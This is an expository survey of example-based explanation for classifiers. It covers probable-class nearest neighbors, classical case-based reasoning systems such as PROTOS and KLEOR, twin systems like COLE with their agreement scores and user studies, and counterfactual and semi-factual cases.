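Showing only the predicted class hides how similar the alternatives are. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, address this with probable-class nearest neighbors. Their method takes the ten classes that an existing classifier $C$ considers most likely and retrieves the nearest training image from each. A second network $S$, the comparator, looks at the query and each retrieved image and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether they show the same class. The new score of class $c$ is

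$$\text{score}(c) = C(x)_c \times S(x, n_c)$$

where $n_c$ is the image retrieved from that class. Suppose the classifier gives Caspian tern 60% and elegant tern 30%, and the comparator gives their images 0.3 and 0.9. The scores are 0.18 and 0.27, so the answer changes to elegant tern.

The comparator learns from pairs of training images. In half the pairs, both images come from the same class. The rest pair images from different classes that the classifier tends to confuse, which forces the comparator to learn small differences between similar species. Choosing those different classes at random instead lowered accuracy on birds from 88.6% to 86.6%.

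With ResNet-50 as the original classifier, re-scoring raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% on birds, from 89.7% to 91.1% on car models and from 85.8% to 86.3% on dog breeds. It was more accurate than EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr on all three datasets. Weaker bird classifiers gained much more, with one rising from 60.2% to 71.1%. The method took about seven times as long as ResNet-50 alone.

When the researchers chose among the ten classes using only the comparator's score, instead of multiplying the two scores, accuracy on dogs fell to 83.4%, below that of the original classifier. The retrieved images therefore explain only part of the result. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the method shows how the labels were re-ranked but not how the original classifier chose them. The comparator is also a neural network, and the user cannot tell from its single score which differences between the two birds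 produced it.

Sixty lay users judged whether bird labels were correct after seeing either five images from the predicted class or one image from each of the five most likely classes. Their accuracy was 54.6% with the predicted class alone and 64.6% with the five classes. With the five classes, they rejected more of the wrong labels (49.3% vs. 22.3%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (79.8% vs. 91.0%). Roughly half the labels were wrong in this study too. At the system's actual accuracy of 88.6%, users who accepted and rejected labels at the same rates would be right about 76% of the time with the five classes and 83% with the predicted class alone.

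### How much of the decision the patches explain

CHM-Corr's five displayed pairs explain an image's position in the ranking more completely than a heatmap added after a prediction could, because their similarities add up to the score. They do not explain why the image was among the 50 candidates, which depends on the whole-image embedding and has all the problems of an opaque metric. If the search finds no images of the correct class, comparing patches cannot recover it. In an example from the 2024 study, a user kept changing the patches for a photograph of a chipping sparrow, and CHM-Corr returned four other kinds of sparrow in turn but never the right one.

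The shortlist can also determine the answer before the program compares any patches. If at least 41 of the 50 candidates belong to one class, at least 11 of the top 20 must belong to it, however the program sorts them. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often this happens. It may be common on ImageNet, where the 20 nearest images in the plain search all belonged to a single class for 37% of test photographs. When the shortlist determines the answer, the boxes explain why those particular images appear on the screen but not why the program chose their class.

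A result from the *PCNN* study also suggests that much of EMD-Corr's accuracy comes from the shortlist. The study retrieved one bird image from each of the ten likeliest classes and chose the class with the smallest earth mover's distance between patches. This method was only 54.8% accurate, compared with 85.0% for EMD-Corr with the same kind of features. The two procedures differ in detail, but the main difference is that each class had only one image, so a class could not benefit from having many images on the shortlist.

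The display also leaves out votes for other classes. CHM-Corr correctly labeled a sketch of a trilobite, an extinct sea animal, even though only two of the top 20 images were trilobites. The low confidence score of 10% reflects this weak support, but the user cannot see the other 18 images or their matching patches.

Even a box around a beak gives less information about why two images matched than it seems to. The network computes each patch's vector through many layers that mix neighboring positions, so the vector can contain information from well outside the box. Training also determines which patches have similar vectors, just as it does for whole images.

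More recent methods address some of these problems. *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (2025) matches points in the query with points in a set of example images and scores each class by its share of the matches:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{\text{matches with images of class } c}{\text{all matches}}$$

Each match is a vote, so a user who sees all the matches can recompute the answer. The method needs no additional training, but it relies on a pre-trained network to match points.

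Such matches can be wrong even when the features are good. *Déjà Vu* (2026) reports that the correct counterpart of a point is often among the top candidates, but that taking only the nearest one misses it. To address this, it favors matches that also hold in reverse, so that a search from the second image leads back to the starting point.

Other work focuses on how to display the matches. In *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) combine a network's internal activations with relevance scores to show which details match in two photographs, for example of the same individual animal. Experts in identifying animals unanimously preferred the results to earlier explanations. The displays also looked more plausible for correct matches than for incorrect ones that had the same similarity score. They may therefore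 help people catch errors that the score misses, but these results don't show that the displays are faithful to the network's computation.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) shows images that are typical of the predicted class instead of those closest to the query. In a test on 100 images, the selected neighbors averaged a distance of 6.87 from the query, compared with 4.92 for the ordinary nearest neighbors. A typical example may make a wrong label easier to spot, but it is less likely to be a case that a nearest-neighbor classifier would have used.

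## How classical case-based systems explained their answers

Long before neural networks retrieved images, developers of case-based reasoning systems had to choose whether to show the case a program had used or the case that best supported its answer. Although these programs usually compared named attributes, using weights a person could read, some developers concluded that the most similar case was often the wrong one to show.

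### The cycle in PROTOS

PROTOS, a classification program that Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter developed in the 1980s, is one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples of the cycle of retrieving, reusing, revising and retaining cases. It stores its cases in a network, along with their categories and general knowledge about the subject. Some links, called remindings, lead from a feature to the categories or cases it suggests.

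To retrieve a case, PROTOS combines the remindings from all the features of the new problem, finds the category they point to, and checks that category's most typical cases first. Two features can match without being identical if the general knowledge connects them. If the program doesn't recognize a feature, it prompts the user to explain how the feature relates to the rest of the network.

Reuse is simple in a classification program, because the program gives the new problem the category of the case it matched. Revision means testing the answer, for instance by asking a teacher, and repairing it if it is wrong. In the last step, PROTOS links the new case to its features. It also links neighboring cases that differ in only a few features and labels each link with the differences. If the new case hardly differs from an old one, the program may merge the two or not store the new one.

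CASEY, a heart failure program by Phyllis Koton, stores the causal explanation of each patient's diagnosis along with the observed features, so a retrieved case includes the reasons the earlier diagnosis made sense.

### Similarity in named attributes

Simpler systems compare attributes directly. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, describe a program that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight, gender, last meal, hours of drinking and units of alcohol. The similarity between a stored case $X$ and a query $Q$ is a weighted average over the attributes $a$:

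$$\text{Sim}(X, Q) = \frac{\sum_a w_a\, \text{sim}_a(X_a, Q_a)}{\sum_a w_a}$$

For a numeric attribute, $\text{sim}_a$ is 1 minus the difference between the two values divided by the attribute's range. For a categorical attribute such as gender, it is 1 if the values match and 0 if they don't.

A user can read this formula and dispute it. If units of alcohol have a weight of 3 and body weight has a weight of 1, a mismatch in alcohol units counts three times as much as an equally large mismatch in body weight. Users can't dispute the 1,207th number in an embedding this way, because nobody knows what it measures.

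A readable formula can still be a bad one, but its faults are easier to find. The rule for categories treats "no meal" as completely different from both "snack" and "full meal". In *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, an earlier version of the paper, Bridge and Cummins (2005) suggest ranking the meals as none, snack, lunch and full, which would give "none" a similarity of 2/3 to "snack" and 1/3 to "lunch". Correcting a similar fault in an embedding would usually require more training.

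### Transparency and justification

Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt (2005), in *Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, sort explanations by five goals. These are to show how the system reached its answer (transparency), to show why the answer is a good one (justification), to show why the system's strategy is relevant, to clarify its concepts, and to teach the user about the subject.

An explanation meant to make a system transparent must describe its computation accurately. A justification can succeed with evidence that the system never used, much as a doctor can support a hunch with a test ordered afterwards. In a nearest-neighbor system, one case can seem to serve both purposes, since it contributed to the vote and its known outcome is evidence for the answer. Cummins and Bridge aim only for justification. They want to convince users that a prediction is correct, and the case they show may not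 be one that decided it.

### A case closer to the boundary

Suppose a program tells a man that he is over the alcohol limit and shows him the case of someone who drank slightly more and was also over. He could reply that the extra drink made the difference. A case of someone who drank less and was still over is harder to dismiss, because if that person was over the limit, the man who drank more should certainly be over it too. This is called an a fortiori argument.

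Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, turned this idea into a method. They argue that the most convincing cases lie between the query and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The program first predicts a class $c$ in the ordinary way, then scores the stored cases again by their usefulness as explanations:

$$\text{Exp}(X, Q, c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } X \text{ has a different class from } c \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_a w_a\, \text{exp}_a(X_a, Q_a, c)}{\sum_a w_a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

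An expert draws a curve $\text{exp}_a$ for each attribute and class. If the prediction is "over the limit", the curve for alcohol gives a high score to people who drank somewhat less than the man and a low score to people who drank more. The score also falls for people who drank far less, because they are too different from him for a good comparison.

Suppose the man drank 10 units and weighs 70 kg. Four stored people differ from him only in alcohol and body weight, which count equally and have ranges of 20 units and 50 kg. Suppose also that usefulness equals ordinary similarity for differences toward the boundary (less alcohol or more body weight) and falls five times as fast for differences away from it.

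| Case | Units | Weight | Outcome | Similarity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 68 kg | over | **0.955** | 0.775 |
| B | 8 | 75 kg | over | 0.900 | **0.900** |
| C | 7 | 80 kg | under | 0.825 | 0 |
| D | 14 | 60 kg | over | 0.800 | 0 |

Person A is the nearest case, with a similarity that is the average of 0.95 for alcohol and 0.96 for weight. But A drank more than the man and weighs less, so A's usefulness scores are only 0.75 and 0.80. The program therefore shows B, who drank less, weighs more and was still over the limit.

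If the program predicts from the single nearest case, A alone produced the answer, and deleting B from the store would not change it. B is a good justification for the answer but does not show how the program reached it. So even a system that predicts entirely from its cases can display a case that played no part in the prediction.

There was little early evidence for this method. Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred the case nearer the boundary in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was a query identical to its nearest neighbor.

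The method also depends on knowing that drinking more alcohol makes someone more likely to be over the limit and that weighing more makes them less likely to be. No expert could specify such relationships for the individual numbers in an embedding. Later researchers have adapted semi-factuals, which rely on the same "even if" reasoning, to images.

### Finding the boundary without an expert

With five attributes and two classes, the expert may have to draw ten curves. Cummins and Bridge's method, KLEOR, needs only the ordinary similarity measure. It finds the nearest case with a different outcome, called the nearest miss, and then picks the case with the predicted outcome that is most similar to the nearest miss. In the example, the nearest miss is C. Its similarity is 0.925 to B, 0.780 to A and 0.625 to D, so KLEOR also chooses B.

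This can go wrong if a class occupies an irregular region, because the case most similar to the nearest miss may lie on the far side of that miss, well away from the query. A second version of KLEOR therefore requires the chosen case to be more similar to the query than the nearest miss is. A third makes this comparison separately for each attribute and prefers cases that are closer to the query on as many attributes as possible. The nearest miss may also be a stray case on the query's own side of the boundary. To avoid this, all three versions use a nearest miss that is farther from the query's closest same-class case than the query is.

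Cummins and Bridge tested the methods on breathalyzer results from 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs. They showed 30 staff and students from their department a correct prediction with two explanation cases, and asked which case was more convincing. Each person made six comparisons. The method with expert-drawn curves won 14 of its 90 comparisons and lost 70. Against the simplest version of KLEOR, it lost 27 to 2. Cummins and Bridge were surprised by the expert method's poor showing, and suggested that their crude treatment of categories such as meals had disadvantaged it.

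The experiment compared ways of finding a case near the boundary but left out the plain nearest neighbor, so it does not show that people prefer boundary cases. KLEOR also failed to find a suitable case for 20% to 41% of queries, depending on the version, and fell back on the nearest case with the predicted outcome.

The first two versions would work in a neural embedding because they need only a similarity score. The user would have more trouble following the argument from B, which works only if the user can see that B drank less and weighs more.

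### Evidence on both sides

Matching features can also mislead. David McSherry made this point about prediction tasks, as *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) recounts. Suppose the man and B had both eaten a full meal. The match makes them more similar, so a list of shared features would seem to give the meal as a reason for the verdict "over the limit", even though a full meal makes that verdict less likely. B is still relevant, because B was over the limit despite the meal, but the user needs to know that the meal counts against the verdict.

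McSherry's remedy was to list supporting and opposing features separately. A simple way to tell them apart is to count how often each feature occurs with each verdict. If 10 of 50 people over the limit had eaten a full meal, compared with 25 of 50 under it, the meal opposes a verdict of "over the limit". A distance between embeddings also ignores whether a shared feature supports or opposes the verdict, and embeddings have no named features that a developer could sort this way.

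According to Aamodt and Plaza, HYPO, a legal program from Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts, uses precedents to interpret a dispute and to produce and assess arguments for both parties, instead of settling on a single answer. It groups cases under dimensions specific to the field.

In the drinking example, such an argument might begin with the prosecution citing B. The defense answers with C, who was under the limit. The prosecution replies that C drank less than the accused and weighs more, so C's result does not suggest the accused was under the limit. The defense cannot dismiss B on similar grounds.

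A similarity vote weighs the same people differently. Among the three nearest cases, C adds 0.825 to the total for "under", although C is poor evidence for that verdict. A adds more to "over" than B does, although A is the weaker precedent. The vote measures how close each person is to the accused but does not account for the direction in which they differ.

*The Fun Begins with Retrieval* (Rissland, 2006) stresses how much work explanation and argument require after a program has found relevant cases. A neural model that only counts or averages their labels does almost none of that work.

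### Cases compared with rules

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, tested the common belief that people find cases persuasive. They asked 37 people to rate how convincing they found predictions about whether drinkers were over the limit. Each prediction came with the case it was based on, a rule, or no explanation. People found the predictions significantly more convincing with cases than with rules. Gates and Leake (2021), in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, write that, to their knowledge, this was the first study of its kind with human subjects.

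Few studies with human subjects followed. Gates and Leake surveyed 16 projects on explaining case-based systems and found that only five, including the 2003 study, had tested explanations on people. Another of the five had only two participants. None used data from a system that adapts old solutions to new problems, so they tested the display of cases but little of what distinguishes case-based reasoning from a nearest-neighbor search.

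The largest of the five tested a system that advises doctors on whether to admit or discharge patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. In one part, 106 medical experts rated their confidence in the system and the suitability of the cases it showed. In another, 14 experts judged whether the nearest neighbor or a specially selected case explained a decision better. Doyle and Cunningham, in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, conclude that explanations made the system more useful to practitioners. The cases came with a text about their relevant features and an estimate of the system's confidence, so this result can't be attributed to the cases alone.

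Gates and colleagues reported that participants favored boundary cases for the bronchiolitis task but not for the blood alcohol task or a third task, called e-clinic. They suspected that the direction in which each feature counted was less obvious in the more complex medical task.

Gates and colleagues again studied explanations of blood-alcohol predictions, this time with 89 participants, most with a background in science or technology. Each participant rated explanations of 12 predictions on five-point scales for convincingness, trust and usefulness in assessing the system's decision. Participants rated the nearest case alone well, and a table comparing it with the query helped somewhat. Adding the nearest case with the opposite outcome lowered all three ratings.

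An opposing case that made participants less convinced may have helped them, even if it lowered ratings. The researchers had chosen the 12 queries so that the system would get about half of them wrong, and they did not tell participants which. Yet none of the four displays received negative ratings overall.

The 2003 study included no rule-based explanations, so it confirms that people like cases but not that they prefer them to rules. A later study, *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples. Rules seemed to help people identify which factor had decided the system's advice, an advantage the 2003 study did not measure, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict what the system would do. Leake (2022) acknowledges that case-based explanation needs more evaluation.

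## Twin systems that explain a separate network by cases

The classical programs predicted from their cases, even when they displayed a different case. In a twin system, a neural network with no case store makes the prediction, and a separate retriever supplies cases to explain it. The developer's main problem is to give the retriever a similarity measure that matches what the network has learned.

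### The definition and the survey

Keane and Kenny define a twin system by five conditions. The table applies them to their example of a network that predicts house prices.

| Condition | House-price example |
|---|---|
| Two techniques | The system combines a neural network with case-based reasoning, usually a k-nearest-neighbor search |
| Separate modules | The network and the retriever run independently, side by side |
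| Common dataset | Both use the same records of past sales |
| Feature-weight mapping | The developer extracts from the network how much location, size and number of rooms matter, and the retriever searches with those weights |
| Division of labor | The network predicts the price, and the retriever finds similar houses to explain it |

The last condition rules out many hybrids. If a network only computes features or weights for a nearest-neighbor search that makes the prediction, the system is a pipeline, not a twin. This excludes Card and colleagues' classifier. Programs that forecast sea temperatures by alternating between a network and stored cases are also excluded, because both parts predict. Keane and Kenny left open whether Papernot and McDaniel's method qualifies.

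Early in 2019, they searched Google Scholar for earlier twins and checked the titles and abstracts of 1,102 papers. They kept 379 for a closer look and read 90 in full. Only 34 described true twins, and these covered 21 unique systems because some groups had published the same system several times. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

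### Global and local weights

The first true twins appeared in 1999. According to the survey, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) compared four ways of extracting weights from a network, of which "sensitivity" and "activity" seemed to work best. Sensitivity measures how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to zero, averaged over the $n$ training examples:

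$$S_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in L} \left| P^0(x) - P^i(x) \right|$$

Here $L$ is the training set, $P^0(x)$ is the network's normal prediction for example $x$, and $P^i(x)$ is its prediction with feature $i$ set to zero. Suppose zeroing the location score changes the predicted prices of two houses by \$80,000 and \$60,000, and zeroing the size changes them by \$20,000 and \$10,000. Location gets a weight of 70,000 and size a weight of 15,000, so a difference in location counts for much more in the search than a difference in size.

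The retriever uses the same global weights for every query, but a network may treat features differently in different regions of the data. A swimming pool, for instance, might raise the network's predicted price in a warm town and have no effect in a cold one. The KAIST group found that local weights, which can vary from query to query, worked markedly better. However, its local method trained a network to produce the weights instead of predictions, so it could not explain an existing network.

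In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues at UCLA took another approach to explaining a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They looked for the training patients whose hidden-layer vectors were closest to the new patient's. Later neural systems use the same embedding search. Their paper included no detailed results or user trials, but later reviews often cited it as the origin of the idea and overlooked the Korean work.

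In the mid-2000s, Conor Nugent and Pádraig Cunningham in Dublin used a trained network to set local weights for a case search. They made many slightly altered copies of a query, labeled them with the network, fitted a linear model to the labels, and used its coefficients as the weights. LIME, a popular explanation method from 2016, also fits a linear model to a network's outputs around a query, but uses it to rank features.

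### Searching by contributions

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed describing each case by what its features contributed to the network's output. They called the method COLE, for "contributions oriented local explanations". In a linear model, feature $i$ has a value $x_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and its contribution is

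$$c_i = w_i x_i$$

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so COLE estimates each feature's contribution by tracing the output back to the inputs. Kenny and Keane tried three methods for this. The first, layer-wise relevance propagation, is also the basis of BiLRP. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's output with its output on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network.

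The program first runs every training example through the network. For each example, it calculates how much each feature contributed to the output for the predicted class, or to the single output if the network has only one, and stores this list of contributions in place of the raw features. It calculates the same list for the query, then runs an ordinary nearest-neighbor search over the stored lists.

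Suppose a linear model scores houses from 0 to 10 on location and size, then adds \$100,000 to the price for each location point and \$10,000 for each size point. The contributions below are in thousands of dollars.

| House | Location, size | Contributions | Predicted price | Distance by features | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 5, 5 | 500, 50 | \$550,000 | | |
| A | 6, 5 | 600, 50 | \$650,000 | **1** | 100 |
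| B | 5, 8 | 500, 80 | \$580,000 | 3 | **30** |

A search by raw features retrieves A, whose predicted price is \$100,000 higher than the query's. A search by contributions retrieves B, which is much larger but differs little in the feature that matters most to the price.

Because this model is linear, suitable global weights would also have found B. Contributions work better when a feature's effect varies. For example, a pool that adds nothing in a cold town counts the same as no pool when houses are compared by contributions, but with global weights it would still match a pool anywhere else.

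Contributions can also match when the features don't. Suppose a network's price is \$50,000 times location times size. A house that scores 2 for location and 6 for size costs \$600,000, and so does one that scores 6 for location and 2 for size. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, assigns \$300,000 to each feature in both houses, so the distance between their contributions is 0. The retriever would explain the price of a large house in a poor location by pointing to a small house in a good one. Keane and Kenny had warned that a twin works only if the neighbors' relationship to the query isn't too complex and the user knows enough to follow it.

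### How often the twins agree

Kenny and Keane tested the weights by using the retriever as a classifier. Their agreement score is the share of test examples for which the neighbor vote matches the network's prediction, correct or not.

They chose datasets on which an unweighted neighbor search was relatively inaccurate and a network did better, so that good weights could improve the search. They also removed the training cases that the network misclassified, because the labels of these cases contradict the network and would have lowered agreement even with perfect weights. The table gives the average agreement over seven datasets, including census records, credit defaults and positions from the game Connect-4.

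| Weights for the neighbor search | Type | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.1% |
| Sensitivity | Global | 94.4% |
| Perturbation (changing each feature by 20%) | Global | 94.9% |
| Connection weights (four datasets only) | Global | 95.4% |
| Local linear model | Local | 93.3% |
| COLE with layer-wise relevance propagation | Local | 97.9% |
| COLE with integrated gradients | Local | 98.7% |
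| COLE with DeepLIFT | Local | 99.0% |

All three versions of COLE did better than the older methods. Connection weights, which multiply and add the network's parameters along each path from input to output, seem better than they are because Kenny and Keane could use them on only four datasets, where the unweighted search already agreed with the network 94.7% of the time and perturbation reached 96.6%. Over all seven datasets, Nugent and Cunningham's local linear model, which Kenny and Keane ran with LIME's software, agreed with the network less often than sensitivity and perturbation did, so local weights are not always better.

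Agreement was lower when the misclassified training cases were left in, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. A twin used in practice would presumably keep those cases, so the published averages overstate how often it would agree with its network.

Some of COLE's agreement with the network also comes from how it describes a case. When there are several classes, the program uses the network's predicted class to choose which contributions to calculate, so the search already uses the network's answer for the query. Examples with different predicted classes get their contributions through different output weights, which tends to separate them. The results fit this explanation, as COLE with DeepLIFT reached 100% agreement on all three datasets with more than two classes and averaged 98.3% on the four with two classes, where the network had a single output. Kenny and Keane also suggest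 that the extra output weights make the classes easier to separate.

### Extending COLE to images

Averaging or comparing the contributions of single pixels would make little sense for photographs, because the same object can appear anywhere in the image. For convolutional networks, which detect visual patterns across an image, Kenny and Keane therefore applied COLE to a later layer, where each number represents a feature the network has extracted. They compared this with a search on the same layer's activations (its outputs).

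| Images | Agreement by activations | Agreement by contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 128 features | 81.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | 78.3% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, features from a pre-trained network | 70.5% | 98.4% |

An activation is large whenever its feature is present, even if the feature has no bearing on the predicted class. Weighting each activation by its effect on that class removes much of the similarity between cases that comes from irrelevant features. When only one layer of weights separates the features from the class scores, the program multiplies each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. A later version, COLE-HP, uses this multiplication, known as the Hadamard product.

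Contributions take longer to calculate than activations, but the extra time was modest. Preparing 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 features each took almost two hours on a laptop. After that, calculating each query's contributions took less than 30 seconds, and the search took less than 0.05 seconds.

Kenny and Keane illustrated the method with a handwritten 6 that the network labeled 0. The three retrieved training images were all labeled 0 but looked rather like sixes, so Kenny and Keane considered the mistake reasonable. For a correctly labeled 4, they added heatmaps of the most important feature, which highlighted the gap at the top of the digit. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) evaluated this combination of cases and highlighted image parts with users.

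### People judging misclassified digits

When an explanation makes a classifier's error look reasonable, people may see it as less of an error. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people, on a digit classifier explained by a case-based twin. In both, people who saw the retrieved cases rated misclassifications as more correct than those who didn't see them.

*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to three user studies. People judged right and wrong classifications with or without example cases, and the classifier's error rate varied from 3% to 60%. They were asked how correct and how reasonable each classification was, and about the system as a whole, including their trust in it and satisfaction with it.

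Kenny and colleagues found that the examples affected only how people saw the errors. Correct classifications probably left little room for improvement, since most people can recognize a clear digit without help. In the 2020 experiments, people trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above 4%, and Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) write in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that explanations did not offset people's negative view of a model that made errors.

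The cases therefore changed how people saw single mistakes but not how they saw the classifier. A higher rating may reflect a real insight into why the network confused a 6 with a 0, namely that the training data contains zeros shaped like sixes, but it is undesirable when someone's job is to catch errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that similar-looking neighbors also led people to accept wrong labels for dog breeds. The ratings also don't show whether the retrieved cases had anything to do with the network's mistake, because any zero that looked like a six might have had the same effect on people.

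Digits are an easy test because people already know them. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested 96 people to see how expertise affects the understanding of such examples. According to their 2025 follow-up, *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, non-experts had difficulty with the examples in an unfamiliar domain. In the follow-up, 98 native English speakers judged digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant saw 36 classifications, half of them wrong, with three training images from the predicted class. One group saw COLE-HP's neighbors, and the other saw images chosen for being typical of the class.

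| Measure | COLE-HP neighbors | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of accurate judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more skeptical of wrong labels but not of correct ones. Trust, satisfaction and the perceived helpfulness of the explanations did not differ significantly. The study had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether seeing COLE-HP's neighbors was better or worse than seeing none.

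The more useful display was also less specific to the query. Ford and Keane rank training images by how closely they match the median image of the predicted class in its most important regions. Their formula does not include the query, so if the program ranks the whole class this way, every image that the network labels "four" gets the same three examples. Those examples help users check the label by showing what a four normally looks like, but they give no information about why the network chose "four" for a particular image.

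### Agreement and the reason for an answer

The network in a twin system never uses the retrieved cases, so the argument that they explain it faithfully depends on the claim that the retriever reproduces the reasons for the network's output. The agreement scores are weak evidence for that claim.

A twin system can agree with the network on every prediction without explaining any of them. Suppose its retriever ignores the query's features and returns a random training example labeled with the class the network has just predicted. If the twin predicts from this example, it always agrees with the network, but its cases show only the predicted class, which the user already knew.

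Kenny and Keane's results show a milder version of this problem. All three versions of COLE agreed with the network on every Connect-4 test example, although they divide credit among the features differently and so may retrieve different cases. On handwritten digits, searches by activations and by contributions both agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Agreement scores near 100% don't show which of two neighbors is the better explanation.

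Kenny and Keane describe twins as "much closer to justification than transparency", so a retrieved case need only be good evidence for the answer. This position is consistent and resembles Cummins and Bridge's, but Kenny and Keane also claim, when discussing their image results, that twins may provide transparency.

Keane and colleagues make the stronger claim that a single case-based twin can stand in for an entire network. They argue that a neighbor search can follow the network's behavior more accurately than LIME's linear models because the search isn't linear. Searching by contributions retrieves examples in which similar features were important to the prediction, and it also makes the retriever's predictions match the network's more closely. They consider this credible evidence that the twin has captured how the network makes its predictions.

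The argument about features is partly convincing. Feature contributions come from the network's computation on the particular query, so they carry more information about the prediction than raw features or a random choice could. If the contributions are accurate, the network processed the retrieved case and the query in similar ways. This does not show whether the case influenced the network's training, and the accuracy of the contributions depends on the method used to estimate them, which needs to be checked separately.

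Keane and colleagues have also loosened the definition. The retriever may now use the network's predictions alone instead of its feature weights, and it may adapt cases as well as retrieve them. The looser definition covers newer methods such as PIECE, which generates altered images to show what would or wouldn't change a prediction, but it also allows twins with a much weaker connection to the network's internal workings. Keane and colleagues concede that a method that uses only predictions will always be approximate.

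Other recent work derives the cases' weights from the network's embeddings. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines features from a deep network with nearest-neighbor attributions, which credit a prediction to particular training examples. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, calculate a contribution for every training case. They study networks that choose among actions, with data that records how well each action would have paid off in each past case. They fit a linear regression from the embeddings to these payoffs. The regression's score for action $a$ is then a weighted sum of past payoffs $r_i(a)$:

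$$\hat{Q}(x, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(x)\, r_i(a), \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \phi(x_i)^\top G^{-1} \phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$, and $G$ is the sum of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ over all training cases. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ can be negative. Suppose the embedding is a single number, equal to 1, 2 and −1 for the three training cases and 2 for the query. Then $G$ is 6, and the coefficients are 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. If an action earned \$30 more than its rival in the third case, that case reduces the action's lead by \$10.

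When a coefficient is negative, an action's past success counts against it, so it would be odd to call this reasoning from a precedent. Yan and colleagues therefore allow a case-based interpretation only when no coefficient is negative. They treat agreement with the network separately. If every score from the regression is within $\varepsilon$ of the network's score, and the regression's highest-scoring action leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, the two must choose the same action. That guarantee holds whatever the signs of the coefficients, and different sets of supporting cases can lead to the same choice. Even when both conditions hold, the network computes its choice without using the regression's weighted sum of cases.

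## Unlike neighbors, counterfactual cases and semi-factuals

The cases that a twin system displays usually share the predicted label, so they don't show the user what would have changed the prediction. The user needs a contrasting case to see that. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives the example of a man whom a program predicts to be over the alcohol limit for driving, and compares him with two stored cases of drinkers who were under it. The last row of the table is an invented addition to the paper's example.

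| Person | Weight | Hours | Gender | Meal | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 80 kg | 1 | male | none | 6 | over |
| Stored case A | 80 kg | 1.5 | male | none | 6 | under |
| Stored case B | 80 kg | 3 | female | full | 6.5 | under |
| Stored case C | 80 kg | 1 | male | full | 6 | over |

Case A is the man's nearest unlike neighbor, the closest stored case whose label differs from the predicted one. It supports a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would alter the outcome. Here, the man would have been under the limit if he had taken another half-hour over his drinks. The woman in case B was also under the limit, but she differs from him in four ways, so he can't tell which of them mattered.

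A semi-factual describes a change that would not alter the outcome. For example, going by case C, the man would still have been over the limit even if he had eaten a full meal. The a fortiori cases in the classical systems were semi-factuals under an older name.

### How far the nearest unlike neighbor is from a changed vote

In the cat-and-dog example, the five nearest cases vote for cat, and the nearest unlike neighbor is the dog at distance 0.6. The distances don't determine how far the query would have to move before the answer changed, though a user might assume it is 0.6. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the query is at 0. Both arrangements below match the six distances.

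| | Cat | Dog | Dog | Cat | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 1.5 |
| Arrangement 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −1.5 |

In arrangement 1, the answer changes to dog once the query moves slightly more than 0.2 to the right, about a third of the distance to the nearest unlike neighbor. At that point the dog at 1.5, originally the farthest case from the query, is closer than the cat at −1.1 and replaces it among the five nearest neighbors. With the weighted vote over all six cases, a move of about 0.007 is enough to change the answer.

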